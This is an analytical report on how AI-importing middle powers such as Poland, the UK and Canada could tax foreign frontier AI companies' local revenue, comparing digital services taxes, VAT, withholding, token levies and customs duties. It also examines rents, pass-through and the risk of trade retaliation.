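# Taxing frontier AI rents in importing countries and the risk of trade retaliation

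## Where the profits from imported AI go

An AI levy is a tax on foreign providers' local sales of AI, whether by subscription or metered use. Hardly any country charges one. It matters most to AI-importing countries, whose people and firms buy most of their advanced AI from abroad, mainly from a few American companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Middle powers such as Canada, the UK, Poland, South Korea and Brazil face the hardest choice, because their markets are big enough for a levy to raise worthwhile sums and they sell enough to the United States for American tariffs to hurt. Whether they can tax AI without drawing those tariffs depends partly on where customers' money goes and whether any company that receives it makes a profit worth taxing.

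### One subscription, from Warsaw to the chip maker

Claude Pro, Anthropic's basic paid plan, costs $20 a month, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. If a designer in Warsaw pays that price plus Polish value added tax (VAT) at 23 per cent, the Polish treasury receives $4.60 a month. VAT is a general consumption tax that domestic and foreign sellers alike must charge. A business that bought the plan could usually reclaim the VAT.

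The other $20 leaves the country almost at once. Suppose the designer's contract is with a regional subsidiary in Ireland, which pays a licence fee to the American parent that owns Claude. The subsidiary might send on $19 and keep $1, spending 60 cents of that on card fees, staff and an office. Ireland would then tax a profit of 40 cents, and Poland would tax no profit. The split is invented, but the pattern is common among multinationals.

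Subscriptions made up 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and metered use made up the rest. Many business customers pay for metered use through a cloud company, which rents out computing power and also resells AI models. Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account of a draft prospectus obtained by Reuters. A bank in Seoul may therefore pay Amazon for Claude, and Anthropic receives what is left after Amazon's cut.

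The American parent spends about as much as it takes in. Sacra's figures show that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $11.60 of every $20 it took in on compute and infrastructure, the chips and data centres that train and run its models. Everything else cost about $9, leaving the company some 67 cents short. Much of the compute bill goes to the same cloud companies that resell Claude. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) lists commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years, plus about $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to the chip designer Broadcom. The cloud companies in turn buy chips, many of them from Nvidia.

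### Why corporate income tax collects so little of it

Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there. That means a fixed place of business, such as an office or a factory, or an agent who regularly wins contracts for the company. A website does not qualify. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose model treaty many others copy, accepts that a server can qualify if it is at the company's disposal, but renting capacity in someone else's data centre generally does not meet that test. Anthropic can therefore sell to customers in Poland without Poland gaining the right to tax its profits from those sales.

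A local sales company would add little to Poland's tax revenue. If a Polish reseller replaced the Irish subsidiary on the same invented margins, Poland would tax 40 cents at its 19 per cent rate and collect about 8 cents a month. Corporate income tax applies only to what remains after costs, and the $19 licence fee is a cost. Tax authorities check such fees against the arm's-length principle, which requires companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. But an unrelated company that only resold Claude would also earn a thin margin, because many firms can run a sales office and only Anthropic has the model.

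None of this requires trickery, and some tax specialists see nothing to fix. In *No Need to Reboot*, Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), writing as advisers at the accounting firm KPMG, argue that selling access to generative AI is fundamentally the same business as selling other cloud services, and that existing rules can deal with it. The rules can deal with it in the sense that they determine where the profit is taxed, but they usually put it outside the importing country's tax base.

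### Revenue, profit and rent

In economics, rent is any payment above the minimum needed to keep the recipient supplying something. A footballer who earns $10 million but would play for as little as $1 million collects $9 million of rent. Frontier model rent is the profit from selling access to the most capable AI models, beyond what it takes to keep the provider supplying them. Rent is an attractive target for taxation because, in principle, a government can take a share of it without reducing supply.

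Revenue and accounting profit are easily mistaken for rent. Revenue is what customers pay. Accounting profit is revenue minus the costs that accountants assign to the period. An AI company's costs include research on models it has not yet released, so it can report a loss while its current models earn far more than they cost to run.

Spending on past research causes the most trouble in measuring rent. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion training a model that will sell for two years, and its investors want 15 per cent a year for their risk. The model then has to bring in about $6.15 billion a year over its running costs to repay them with that return. If it brings in $8 billion a year over those costs, only about $1.85 billion of that is rent in the strict sense. The economist Alfred Marshall's term for the whole $8 billion is quasi-rent, the surplus that something already built earns over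 the cost of operating it.

Once a model exists, its owner will keep selling it in Poland as long as the price after tax covers the cost of serving Polish customers. Poland could therefore tax the quasi-rent, the revenue above that cost, and still get the service. But a developer that expects every country to do this will spend less on the next model. A single middle power is a small enough part of the world market to largely ignore that effect, but thirty acting together could not.

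### Whether AI companies earn rents yet

Anthropic's accounts are unusually open because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's results for the third quarter of 2026, taken from its amended filing with the US securities regulator. Revenue was $16,956 million, twelve times that of a year earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

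OpenAI is doing much worse on the same kind of measure. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that the company had about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Nvidia, by contrast, is profitable.

| Company and period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue | Source |
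|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, first three quarters of fiscal 2026 (to October 2025) | $148bn | $77bn net income | 52 cents | Plowgian and colleagues |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $0.97bn operating profit | 8 cents | Rijo |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $0.57bn operating loss | −3 cents | Rijo |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10bn | $10.9bn adjusted operating loss | −$1.09 | The Next Web |

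The measures differ, and the Nvidia figures are a year older than the rest, but the gap is too wide for accounting differences to explain. Nvidia kept more than half of its revenue after paying for its current research, which looks a good deal like rent on a scarce product. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-notice capacity reflects the same scarcity, since the company says such capacity costs "significantly more" than what it reserves years ahead. Computing power was a large part of the bottleneck in 2026, so those who supplied it could charge for its scarcity.

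The cloud companies' profits from AI are harder to measure, because they report AI together with everything else they rent out. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, take a fee for reselling its models and own part of the company. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its entire advertising business. A Polish tax on AI subscriptions would not reach that income.

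In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plainly earns more than its costs. He points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and dismisses the net loss of about $80 billion as a side effect of the company's rising value. He is right about the net loss, most of which came from revaluing notes that investors can turn into shares. But even without that item, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months. Part of the difference between cash and profit is pay in shares, which came to $2.2 billion in the first half for about 5,300 staff, or more than $400,000 each. This pay uses no cash but reduces the existing owners' share of the company, and some of what looks like missing rent has probably gone to scarce researchers.

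Quasi-rent is easier to find. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue exceeded its compute and infrastructure costs by $7.1 billion, and Sacra notes that those costs include more than answering customers' requests. The models on sale must therefore earn well above what they cost to run, even after resellers' fees. Anthropic spends that surplus, and a little more, on staff and on building the next generation of models. Whether the surplus counts as rent depends on how much of this spending the company needs to stay in business, and with several rivals competing against it, it may need nearly all of it.

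In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about seven times all the money it had raised by the end of June. That valuation makes sense only if they expect profits well above a normal return on the money invested, so any rents are mostly still to come.

### What could enlarge the rents or wipe them out

Cost is the main thing keeping new competitors out. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and few companies could do the same. If only two or three companies survive, they will be able to raise prices, especially if their customers have by then rebuilt their work around one company's models. Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, which is evidence of strong demand but not yet of lock-in. Sacra describes companies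 that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them with each new release. One of them, the legal software firm Spellbook, reportedly shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

AI prices have been falling, which leaves less rent to collect. Anthropic estimates that price cuts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, also push prices down. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released one called Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American firms already offer it on their own servers. A customer whose work Kimi K3 can do will pay Anthropic little more than the cost of running such a model. A frontier company can charge more than that only as far as customers value its lead over such models. Some buyers seem to value it highly, since Anthropic charges $50 per million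 tokens (the units of text a model processes) for the output of its Fable 5.1 model, against $10 for the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

If the lead shrinks, the AI companies will suffer well before their suppliers do. The draft prospectus that Dina describes put Anthropic's infrastructure spending with six partners at a minimum of $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that or must pay it however little capacity it uses. Falling prices could therefore eliminate the rent earned by the company that sells to Warsaw while it still has to pay Google and Broadcom on schedule.

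### Why importing governments care

The sums are still modest. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site. That is about $1.5 billion for all other countries combined. If the share has held, foreign customers paid some $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Use is far more international than revenue, with Anthropic reporting in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use was outside the United States. But consumers bring in a small part of the company's income, and many pay nothing, so a finance ministry that judged its tax base by the number of local users would greatly overestimate it.

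Governments worry more about losing the tax they already collect on work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), which models a country that pays AI rent abroad, cites a figure that taxes take about a third of what an employee costs across the OECD. Suppose a Polish firm replaces an employee who costs $60,000 a year with AI that costs $6,000. The state loses about $20,000 in taxes on the job, but it gets back about $10,300 by taxing the firm's extra $54,000 of profit at 19 per cent. If the AI provider has no serious rival and charges $50,000 instead, the firm's profit rises by only $10,000 and the state gets back $1,900.

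The example ignores whatever the employee earns next, and its second price is far from any offered today, but it illustrates the fear that the saving will move abroad. While AI is cheap, most of the saving stays with the local buyer and is subject to ordinary taxes. As providers gain the power to charge more, the saving leaves the country as a deductible fee. Plowgian and colleagues expect some countries to ask whether the present division of taxing rights is fair. Governments struggled to answer that question in the talks on Pillar One, the OECD plan to let market countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals.

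Some governments did not wait for those talks to finish. They had seen that search engines, social networks and online marketplaces could earn a great deal in a country without having an office there, and several introduced a digital services tax (DST), a tax of a few per cent on the gross local revenue of large digital companies. France began charging 3 per cent in 2019 and the UK 2 per cent in 2020. Because a DST taxes sales, a company owes it even if it has no local office or pays a large licence fee, and this would be as true for AI as for advertising. But AI is less like advertising in its profit margins. A 3 per cent DST takes a tenth of the profit of a platform with a 30 per cent margin. At Anthropic's margin in the second quarter of 2026, it would have taken more than a third of the profit, and in the third quarter it would have added to a loss.

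## How a levy on AI subscriptions would work

Few current digital services taxes would apply to a Claude subscription. Governments designed them in about 2019 for companies that connect people or show them advertisements, and a company that sells access to a model does neither. A country that wants a levy on AI would probably have to amend its law or write a new one.

### What existing digital services taxes cover

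The UK's *Finance Act 2020* (2020) taxes large groups of companies on revenue from social media, search engines and online marketplaces. A social media service must have interaction between users as one of its main purposes, and a marketplace must let users sell things to other users. A ChatGPT subscriber exchanges messages with a model and buys from OpenAI, so ChatGPT fits neither description. TaxWatch, a British research group, points out that the tax also leaves out cloud data services. These are the closest thing to metered access, in which a customer's software sends text to a model and the provider charges by the amount of text.

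It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as a search engine. The Act excludes tools that search only one website but does not otherwise define the term, so the UK tax authority, HMRC, uses its ordinary meaning. *DST16200*, a page in HMRC's manual, defines a search engine as an online service whose core purpose is to let people search for web pages or information across the internet. Chatbots do some of this, but people also use them to draft letters and fix code. HMRC's *DST16400* limits the category to services whose core business is running a search engine, which probably excludes ChatGPT and Claude. A product sold mainly for answering questions from the web would be more likely to count. Advertising beside the AI-written answers in Google's search results is already taxable, because those answers are part of a search engine.

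France reaches much the same result with a different rule. The two taxable services in the Assemblée nationale's *Texte adopté n° 304*, the bill as the lower house passed it, are online interfaces that let users contact and interact with each other, and targeted advertising. The tax does not apply if contact between users is only incidental to the supply of digital content, so a button for sharing a chat with a colleague would not make a chatbot taxable. *Article 299 quater* of the French tax code sets the rate at 3 per cent of receipts before VAT.

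Poland's digital ministry published a draft digital tax law on 31 July 2026 that would also not tax AI subscriptions. According to Rzeczpospolita's *3 proc. podatku cyfrowego od big techów w Polsce. Jest projekt ustawy* (2026), it exempts companies that sell their own goods or services through their own website without acting as an intermediary. The ministry gives the example of a window manufacturer, but OpenAI would seem to qualify too when it sells ChatGPT on its own site.

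| Country | Rate | Taxed services | Paid chatbot | Metered access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2% | Social media, search engines, marketplaces | No, unless it counts as a search engine | No |
| France | 3% | Interfaces that connect users, targeted advertising | No | No |
| Italy | 3% | Interfaces that connect users, targeted advertising, user data | No | No |
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising | No | No |
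| Turkey | 7.5% when introduced in 2020 | Advertising, platforms, digital content including software | Probably | Arguable |
| Poland (draft) | 3% | Interfaces that connect users, targeted advertising, user data | No | No |

Turkey is the exception because its law covers the sale of digital content, including computer programs and applications. A monthly chatbot plan fits that description fairly well. Metered access is more doubtful because the customer receives answers rather than a program.

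### The choices in writing a new levy

A levy on AI has to define what it taxes, which is difficult. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, warn that if the definition depends on a model's size, design or training compute, companies can avoid the tax by relabelling a product or changing it just enough to fall outside. They see more promise in taxing things a tax office can already observe, such as spending on AI services. They also suggest that any company that advertises an AI product should be taxed as an AI company. For an importing country, the simplest tax base is probably what customers pay for access to a general-purpose model, whether by the month or by the token.

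Revenue thresholds can limit which companies owe the tax. The UK charges groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from the taxed services and more than £25 million from British users, and it exempts the first £25 million of British revenue. If the UK added AI to its list of taxed services, a company with £525 million of British AI sales would owe 2 per cent of £500 million, or £10 million. Poland's draft would set thresholds of €1 billion in worldwide revenue and 25 million zlotys in taxed Polish revenue. High thresholds spare small firms the paperwork, but they also mean that nearly all the companies that pay are large and foreign.

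The law must also determine which sales are local. Under the UK Act, a user is British if it is reasonable to assume that the person is normally in the UK or, for a business, that it is established there. Consumers are easy to place from their billing address and card, but employers are harder. If a bank in New York bought 50,000 Claude accounts and its London staff used 5,000 of them, the Act would split the revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis, and counting accounts would make a tenth of it taxable. If the levy went by the address on the contract, none of it would be taxable, and firms in London would have a reason to buy through a foreign parent. With metered access, the provider may know only who pays, because one customer's software can serve people in many countries.

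Governments have mostly kept the rate to a few per cent, but a company's bill also depends on what it can deduct. Poland's draft would let companies deduct from the tax their Polish corporate income tax and their spending in Poland on research and fixed assets. If the draft covered AI, a company that owed 30 million zlotys could cancel the whole bill by investing 30 million in a Polish data centre. Such an offset would make the levy more a way to attract investment than a source of revenue. Australia has proposed a similar offset for platforms that pay news publishers.

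The UK has had little trouble collecting and auditing its digital services tax. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the tax cost £6.3 million to set up and raised £808 million in 2024–25, up from £380 million three years earlier. Each corporate group files one return a year. HMRC found no avoidance or fraud, and companies paid promptly enough that it never had to use its plans for dealing with non-payment. The government was reviewing its own tax, but its explanation for the lack of avoidance is convincing. Companies usually reduce their tax by inflating costs, and costs hardly affect a tax on revenue. AI companies also keep detailed billing records, so an AI levy should be about as easy to check, at least when AI is sold on its own.

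### Five instruments compared

Besides a DST, a country could tax imported AI by having the buyer withhold tax from the payment, relying on VAT, taxing each token or charging a customs duty.

| Instrument | Taxed amount | Who pays it over | What makes a sale local | Rate | How to audit it | Main gap for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST | Gross local revenue of large companies | Foreign seller | User's location | 2–7.5% | Accounts and billing records | Ignores losses; most current laws omit AI |
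| Withholding tax | Payment abroad | Local buyer | Buyer's residence | Often 0–15% under treaties | Buyer's books | Consumers cannot run it; treaties restrict it |
| VAT | Price of each sale | Seller, or the buyer if a business | Customer's location | 23% in Poland | Ordinary VAT returns | Most businesses reclaim it |
| Token tax | Tokens, or the bill for them | AI provider | Billed user's location | 10% in recent proposals | Cloud companies' logs, inspection of models | Free use and models run in-house |
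| Customs duty | Value of data crossing the border | Importer | Point of entry | Zero in Indonesia's tariff | No established method | Trade agreements; models served from local data centres |

VAT already applies to AI and raises significant revenue from consumers, but very little from businesses. When a Polish law firm buys $100 of metered access from an Irish subsidiary, it declares $23 of VAT on its own return and deducts the same $23 as VAT on a business cost. The treasury later collects VAT on the firm's fees to private clients, but it would have collected that anyway. Businesses bear the tax only where they cannot reclaim it, as with banks and hospitals, whose own services are mostly exempt.

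Even so, VAT can bring in more than a DST. Subscriptions make up 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue worldwide. If they made up the same share of Polish sales and private consumers bought all of them, every $100 of sales would yield $4.83 in VAT, compared with $3 from a 3 per cent DST. Some subscribers are businesses, so the real figure is lower. More importantly, Poland already charges this VAT, and someone who spends $20 on Claude may spend $20 less on other things that carry VAT. EU members cannot set a higher VAT rate for a single product, so Poland could not raise the rate on AI alone.

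A withholding tax suits business customers, who already deduct tax from some payments abroad, but not individuals paying by card at home. Tax treaties are the larger obstacle. Most treat a payment for an online service as ordinary business profit, so the permanent establishment rule protects it. Royalties, or payments for the right to use intellectual property, are sometimes open to withholding. However, Wossnig puts the usual treaty caps between the low single digits and the mid-teens in percentage terms. The big royalty in the AI trade, the licence fee an Irish subsidiary pays its American parent, never passes through Poland.

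Customs duty is the least practical of the five. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization promised not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, and they have renewed the promise repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for about two years. Canada and South Korea made the same promise in their trade agreements with the United States. Indonesia created tariff lines for software and other digital goods in 2018 but set them at zero. A country that had made no such promise would still have to value a few kilobytes of text as they crossed the border, and the provider could avoid the duty by answering Polish customers from a data centre in Poland.

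### Why a revenue tax is not a rent tax

If prices stay the same, the share of profit that a revenue tax takes equals the tax rate divided by the company's profit margin. A 3 per cent levy therefore takes 10 per cent of profit at a 30 per cent margin, 60 per cent at a 5 per cent margin and all of it at a 3 per cent margin. At lower margins, the levy causes a loss or deepens an existing one.

The levy takes a larger share of the rent when the rent is small, which is the opposite of what a country trying to tax rent would want. The $10 billion model in the earlier example has to bring in about $6.15 billion a year above its running costs before it earns any rent. If it costs $4 billion a year to run, it earns rent only on sales above about $10.15 billion. If worldwide sales are $12 billion, the rent is about $1.85 billion, and a 3 per cent levy in every country would take $360 million, about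 a fifth of it. If competition cuts sales to $10.15 billion, there is no rent, but the levy still takes about $305 million. If sales rise to $20 billion, the rent is about $9.85 billion and the levy takes only about 6 per cent of it.

The UK softened this problem with an alternative calculation for companies with low margins. A company that chooses it pays 80 per cent of its operating margin multiplied by its taxable revenue, instead of 2 per cent of that revenue. The two methods produce the same bill at a margin of 2.5 per cent, since 80 per cent of 2.5 is 2. With a 1 per cent margin the company would owe 0.8 per cent of revenue, and with a loss it would owe nothing. The relief is limited, because a company that uses it still pays four fifths of its British operating profit on the taxed revenue.

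Such a rule would again raise the question of which costs AI companies can count. The UK lets a company subtract expenses "attributable to" earning its British revenue. Anthropic, for example, covered its computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 but made a loss after its other operating costs. If training next year's model counted as a cost of selling this year's, the company might use the relief for years and owe nothing. If tax officials left out research on future models, it might show a healthy margin and owe the full 2 per cent.

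Governments could tax rent directly with an excess-profits tax, which applies only to returns above some normal level. Faivre and Cen discuss such taxes as a way to share in the gains of dominant AI companies. But they suit an importing country acting alone poorly, because it usually has no right to tax the company's profit. A tax on revenue is a crude substitute, and it is less harmful at 2 or 3 per cent than at 10.

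### Does only a levy at source reach the rent?

Wossnig makes the strongest case for this crude substitute, based on a simulation of an economy with 2,000 households. In the simulation, robots and AI gradually take over most tasks, and a foreign company owns the AI. The company charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added in cognitive work. The markup leaves the country as a licence fee, which local firms deduct from their taxable profits. Once the economy has automated, the fee equals about 13 per cent of national output every year.

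Wossnig then simulates different taxes, averaging five runs for each. Corporate tax raises almost nothing. A 15 per cent tax on income from robots raises 1.5 per cent of output and does not touch the AI fee. Taxes at source, meaning where the customer is, raise much more. A 10 per cent levy on AI income, including the markup, raises 3.7 per cent of output, and a 30 per cent withholding tax on the licence fee raises 4.0 per cent. They also slow the foreign company's purchases of local businesses. Without any tax, it ends up owning 69 per cent of the country's capital. The levy reduces that to 51 per cent, and the withholding tax to 40 per cent if the government hands the proceeds to residents.

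Most of the ranking follows from how Wossnig built the model. Cognitive work produces about half of output, so a markup of 25 per cent comes to about 13 per cent of output, and 30 per cent of that is 3.9 per cent. Corporate tax does not apply to the fee because the model deducts the fee before calculating profit, and competition removes nearly all other profit. The digital levy applies to the fee because Wossnig included the fee in the levy's base. The ranking stayed the same when Wossnig varied the markup between 10 and 40 per cent, but every test kept the deduction, so the ranking was unlikely to change.

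The deduction is realistic, as the Polish reseller's thin margin showed, but Wossnig built it into the model as an assumption about tax law. The word "only" also goes too far, since Wossnig did not model VAT, which governments also charge where the customer is. A government could not readily copy the rates either, because the 10 per cent levy is five times the UK's DST rate and the withholding tax is above what treaties usually allow. At 3 per cent, on the same base and with no change in behaviour, the levy would raise about 1.1 per cent of output, and only in an economy that had already automated most of its work.

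Wossnig's simulation is more informative where the foreign company can respond. The company can gain by booking part of its income in another country, but not by moving its servers abroad, because the levy depends on where the customers are. When Wossnig let the company shift income to the extent that studies of multinationals suggest, revenue from a full set of taxes fell from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. This is one reason to tax what customers pay and ignore payments between subsidiaries.

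In another run, the company supplied less AI as its after-tax income fell. National output dropped to about 78 per cent of what it would have been without the tax, but revenue kept rising with the rate up to 40 per cent. Wossnig had capped the yearly damage to keep the results plausible, so this run does not rule out that raising the rate could at some point reduce revenue.

The figures for foreign ownership also depend on the assumption that the company spends all its income on local assets. If it instead takes all that income home as goods, it ends up owning none of the country's capital.

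### Taxing tokens

Several recent proposals would tax AI by the token. In the United States, the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a federal charge per token, and Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, has suggested a 10 per cent surcharge on token bills to help displaced workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose the most detailed version, a surcharge collected at the point of sale and paid to the government of the customer's country. In their example, $1 of tokens would incur 10 cents of tax. The surcharge would apply only to use by final consumers, and small AI companies would be exempt.

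Irwin and colleagues expect AI companies to under-report tokens, so they propose three stages of checking. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would first compare the reported tokens with their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model directly. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now a government would have to start with audits, the most intrusive stage.

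The usual objection to a charge per token is that the provider decides what a token is. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and a provider could redesign it to produce fewer, longer tokens from the same sentence. The number of tokens also differs between languages, so the charge could cost a Polish speaker more than an English speaker for the same answer. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages and families of models. Models also produce reasoning tokens that neither the customer nor an outside auditor can see.

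Falling prices are just as serious a problem. Dave Friedman, a commentator whose case against Cuban's plan Wossnig summarises, estimates that token prices fall roughly 200-fold a year. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would add 2 per cent to the price of output from Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which costs $50 per million, and 10 per cent to that of Sonnet 5.5, which costs $10. If a model as good as Fable cost 25 cents per million a year later, the same tax would add 400 per cent. Prices for the newest models have not fallen nearly so fast, but a fixed charge would still be highest relative to price for the cheapest models, which earn the least rent.

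Both objections apply to a tax on the number of tokens but not to a percentage of the bill. If the customer pays $100, a 10 per cent surcharge is $10 whether the invoice lists one million tokens or ten million. Irwin and colleagues define their tax as a percentage, yet they defend it against a tax on computing power by arguing that it would stay constant as models became more efficient. That is true only if the government taxes the number of tokens or if prices never change. A percentage tax makes most of their auditing scheme unnecessary, because the tax office can work from invoices, and hiding an invoice is ordinary tax fraud.

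Exempting business use creates a bigger problem for Irwin and colleagues, who want the levy to replace the tax revenue that governments lose when AI does people's jobs. A firm that replaces its accountants with Claude is a business customer, so it would pay nothing. The levy would then be close to an extra VAT on consumers' chatbots. Removing the exemption would make the firm pay, but the levy would then in effect be a digital services tax (DST).

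An importing country would tax sales to its own residents, whether the seller was in California or Beijing, so customers could not avoid the levy by switching to another foreign company. The American critics also argue that a token tax would drive customers to foreign models, which is a sensible worry for a country that taxes its own AI companies wherever they sell.

### Bundles, resellers, free use and local models

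Google and Microsoft both sell office software with AI built in, and neither has to state on its invoices how much of the price is for the AI. Suppose a package cost $12 a month before the company added AI and costs $14 now, while a comparable chatbot costs $20 by itself. If the AI is valued at the price rise, it is worth $2, and a 3 per cent levy comes to 6 cents. If the $14 is divided between the software and the AI in proportion to their separate prices, the AI is worth $8.75 and the levy is 26 cents. The UK's "just and reasonable" rule could support either method. Anthropic, which has no office suite to bundle with its AI, would pay the levy on its full price, so the levy would favour its largest rivals.

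A government could close this gap by taxing the whole package whenever AI is a substantial part of it, or by taxing all cloud software. Both options would be simpler to run, but they would also tax a lot of non-AI software, such as spreadsheets.

A levy can tax the same money twice when AI is sold through a cloud company. Suppose a bank in Seoul pays Amazon $100 for Claude, and Amazon keeps $16 and passes $84 to Anthropic. A 3 per cent levy on both companies' receipts would come to $5.52, compared with $3 if the bank bought directly from Anthropic. The UK review warns that a digital services tax can build up in this way along a supply chain, with no relief. The simplest remedy is to tax only the last foreign company to sell to a local customer, in this case Amazon.

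That rule also helps with products built on someone else's model. A Californian software company might buy metered access from Anthropic and sell a coding assistant to Koreans. Anthropic's sale is between two American companies, so a levy on AI developers alone would not cover that sale. A levy on the last foreign seller would apply to the coding assistant if the Californian company was above the threshold. But it would tax the assistant's whole price, including the part unrelated to Claude. If a Korean company built the assistant instead, the levy would apply to its purchases from Anthropic and not to its own sales.

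Free users pay no subscription, so a levy on subscription revenue raises nothing from them. If a free chatbot carried targeted advertisements, the French and Italian taxes would apply to the advertising revenue, although they do not apply to paid subscriptions. The UK tax covers advertising only when it benefits from a link with a search engine, social network or marketplace, so it would probably not cover advertisements in a chatbot. A tax on the number of tokens could cover free use, but the provider would then owe tax on users who pay it nothing, and would have a strong reason to stop serving them.

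Open-weight models create the widest gap in the levy's coverage. A company that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines pays no one for tokens. If it rents a server instead, it pays for computing power. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that could report how owners use them, but that would be a lot of surveillance for a small tax.

At low rates, though, few customers would switch to avoid the levy. With a 3 per cent levy, a firm with a $1 million AI bill would save $30 000 a year by switching, which would not pay for an engineer to run its own system. A bank that spends $100 million would save $3 million and might consider it. Faivre and Cen also doubt that an appropriately low usage tax would push ordinary companies into building their own AI.

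How much the gap matters depends on the purpose of the levy. If the aim is to tax rent, the country loses little, because a user of Kimi K3 pays roughly what the computing costs. If the aim is to replace taxes on wages, the gap is serious, because a free model can take over a job just as well as an expensive one.

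## Who pays the levy in the end

A provider that pays a levy to the Polish treasury may recover some or all of it by charging Polish customers more. Economists call the final distribution of the cost the tax's incidence, and the share recovered through higher prices its pass-through. The levy takes part of a foreign company's profit if pass-through is close to zero, but acts as a small sales tax on Polish residents if it is close to 100 per cent.

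### When a seller has no reason to raise its price

The argument that foreign companies pay the levy rests on their low costs. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025), an explainer from NYU School of Law, gives the example of Facebook earning $3 billion from British advertisers, with no cost to show one more advertisement. If Britain introduces a 2 per cent tax, Facebook owes $60 million. Facebook had already chosen the price that brought in the most revenue, and because the tax takes the same share of revenue at any price, that price still leaves it with the most money. Facebook therefore keeps its price the same, and its shareholders pay the tax.

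Most companies spend something on each extra customer, which changes the answer. Suppose a customer pays a price p and costs c to serve, and the tax rate is t. The company keeps (1 − t)p − c, which equals (1 − t) × [p − c/(1 − t)]. The factor (1 − t) shrinks profit by the same proportion at every price, so it doesn't affect which price is best. The part in square brackets is the profit of an untaxed company whose cost is c/(1 − t). A monopolist that pays a revenue tax therefore sets its price as if its cost had risen from c to c/(1 − t), and the tax doesn't change its price if c is zero.

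AI companies are only partly in Facebook's position, because every answer from a model uses chips and electricity.

### The same price with two different results

Suppose a company without rivals charges each subscriber $24 a month and spends $8 of that serving them. With a 3 per cent levy, it sets its price as if that cost were $8.25. How much of the extra 25 cents it adds to the price depends on how customers respond to higher prices.

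If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $40, the most profitable price is halfway between $40 and the company's cost. The tax raises that price from $24 to $24.12, so subscribers pay 12 cents of the 72-cent tax on each subscription.

Demand might instead have a constant elasticity of 1.5, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise always loses about 1.5 per cent of customers. The most profitable price is then three times the cost, and the tax raises it to $24.74. Subscribers pay the whole 74-cent tax.

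| Starting from 100 subscribers | Straight-line demand | Constant elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New price | $24.12 | $24.74 |
| Pass-through | 17% | 100% |
| Subscribers who stay | 99.2 | 95.5 |
| Tax collected | $72 | $71 |
| Seller's lost profit | $72 | $71 |
| Buyers' loss | $12 | $73 |

At $24, customers are equally sensitive to price in both cases, and a 1 per cent rise would lose about 1.5 per cent of them. With straight-line demand, customers become more sensitive as the price rises, so the company raises it less than it would under constant elasticity, where their sensitivity stays the same. Even a perfect measurement of how customers respond to today's prices would not show which case applies.

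The seller loses about the same amount in both cases. A company that already charges its most profitable price gains almost nothing by raising it slightly, because the extra it earns from customers who stay is roughly offset by what it loses from those who leave. Buyers' losses are in addition to the seller's. A lobbyist who says that a tax costs American companies as much as it raises and an economist who says that consumers pay all of it can therefore both be right.

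### What is known about AI costs and demand

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48 cents per dollar of sales in the second quarter of 2026 to 58 cents in the third, according to Sacra. Serving an extra customer costs less than 58 cents per dollar of sales, because some of this spending goes on other things. The 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* would imply a cost of only 15 cents, if it measures the margin on serving customers.

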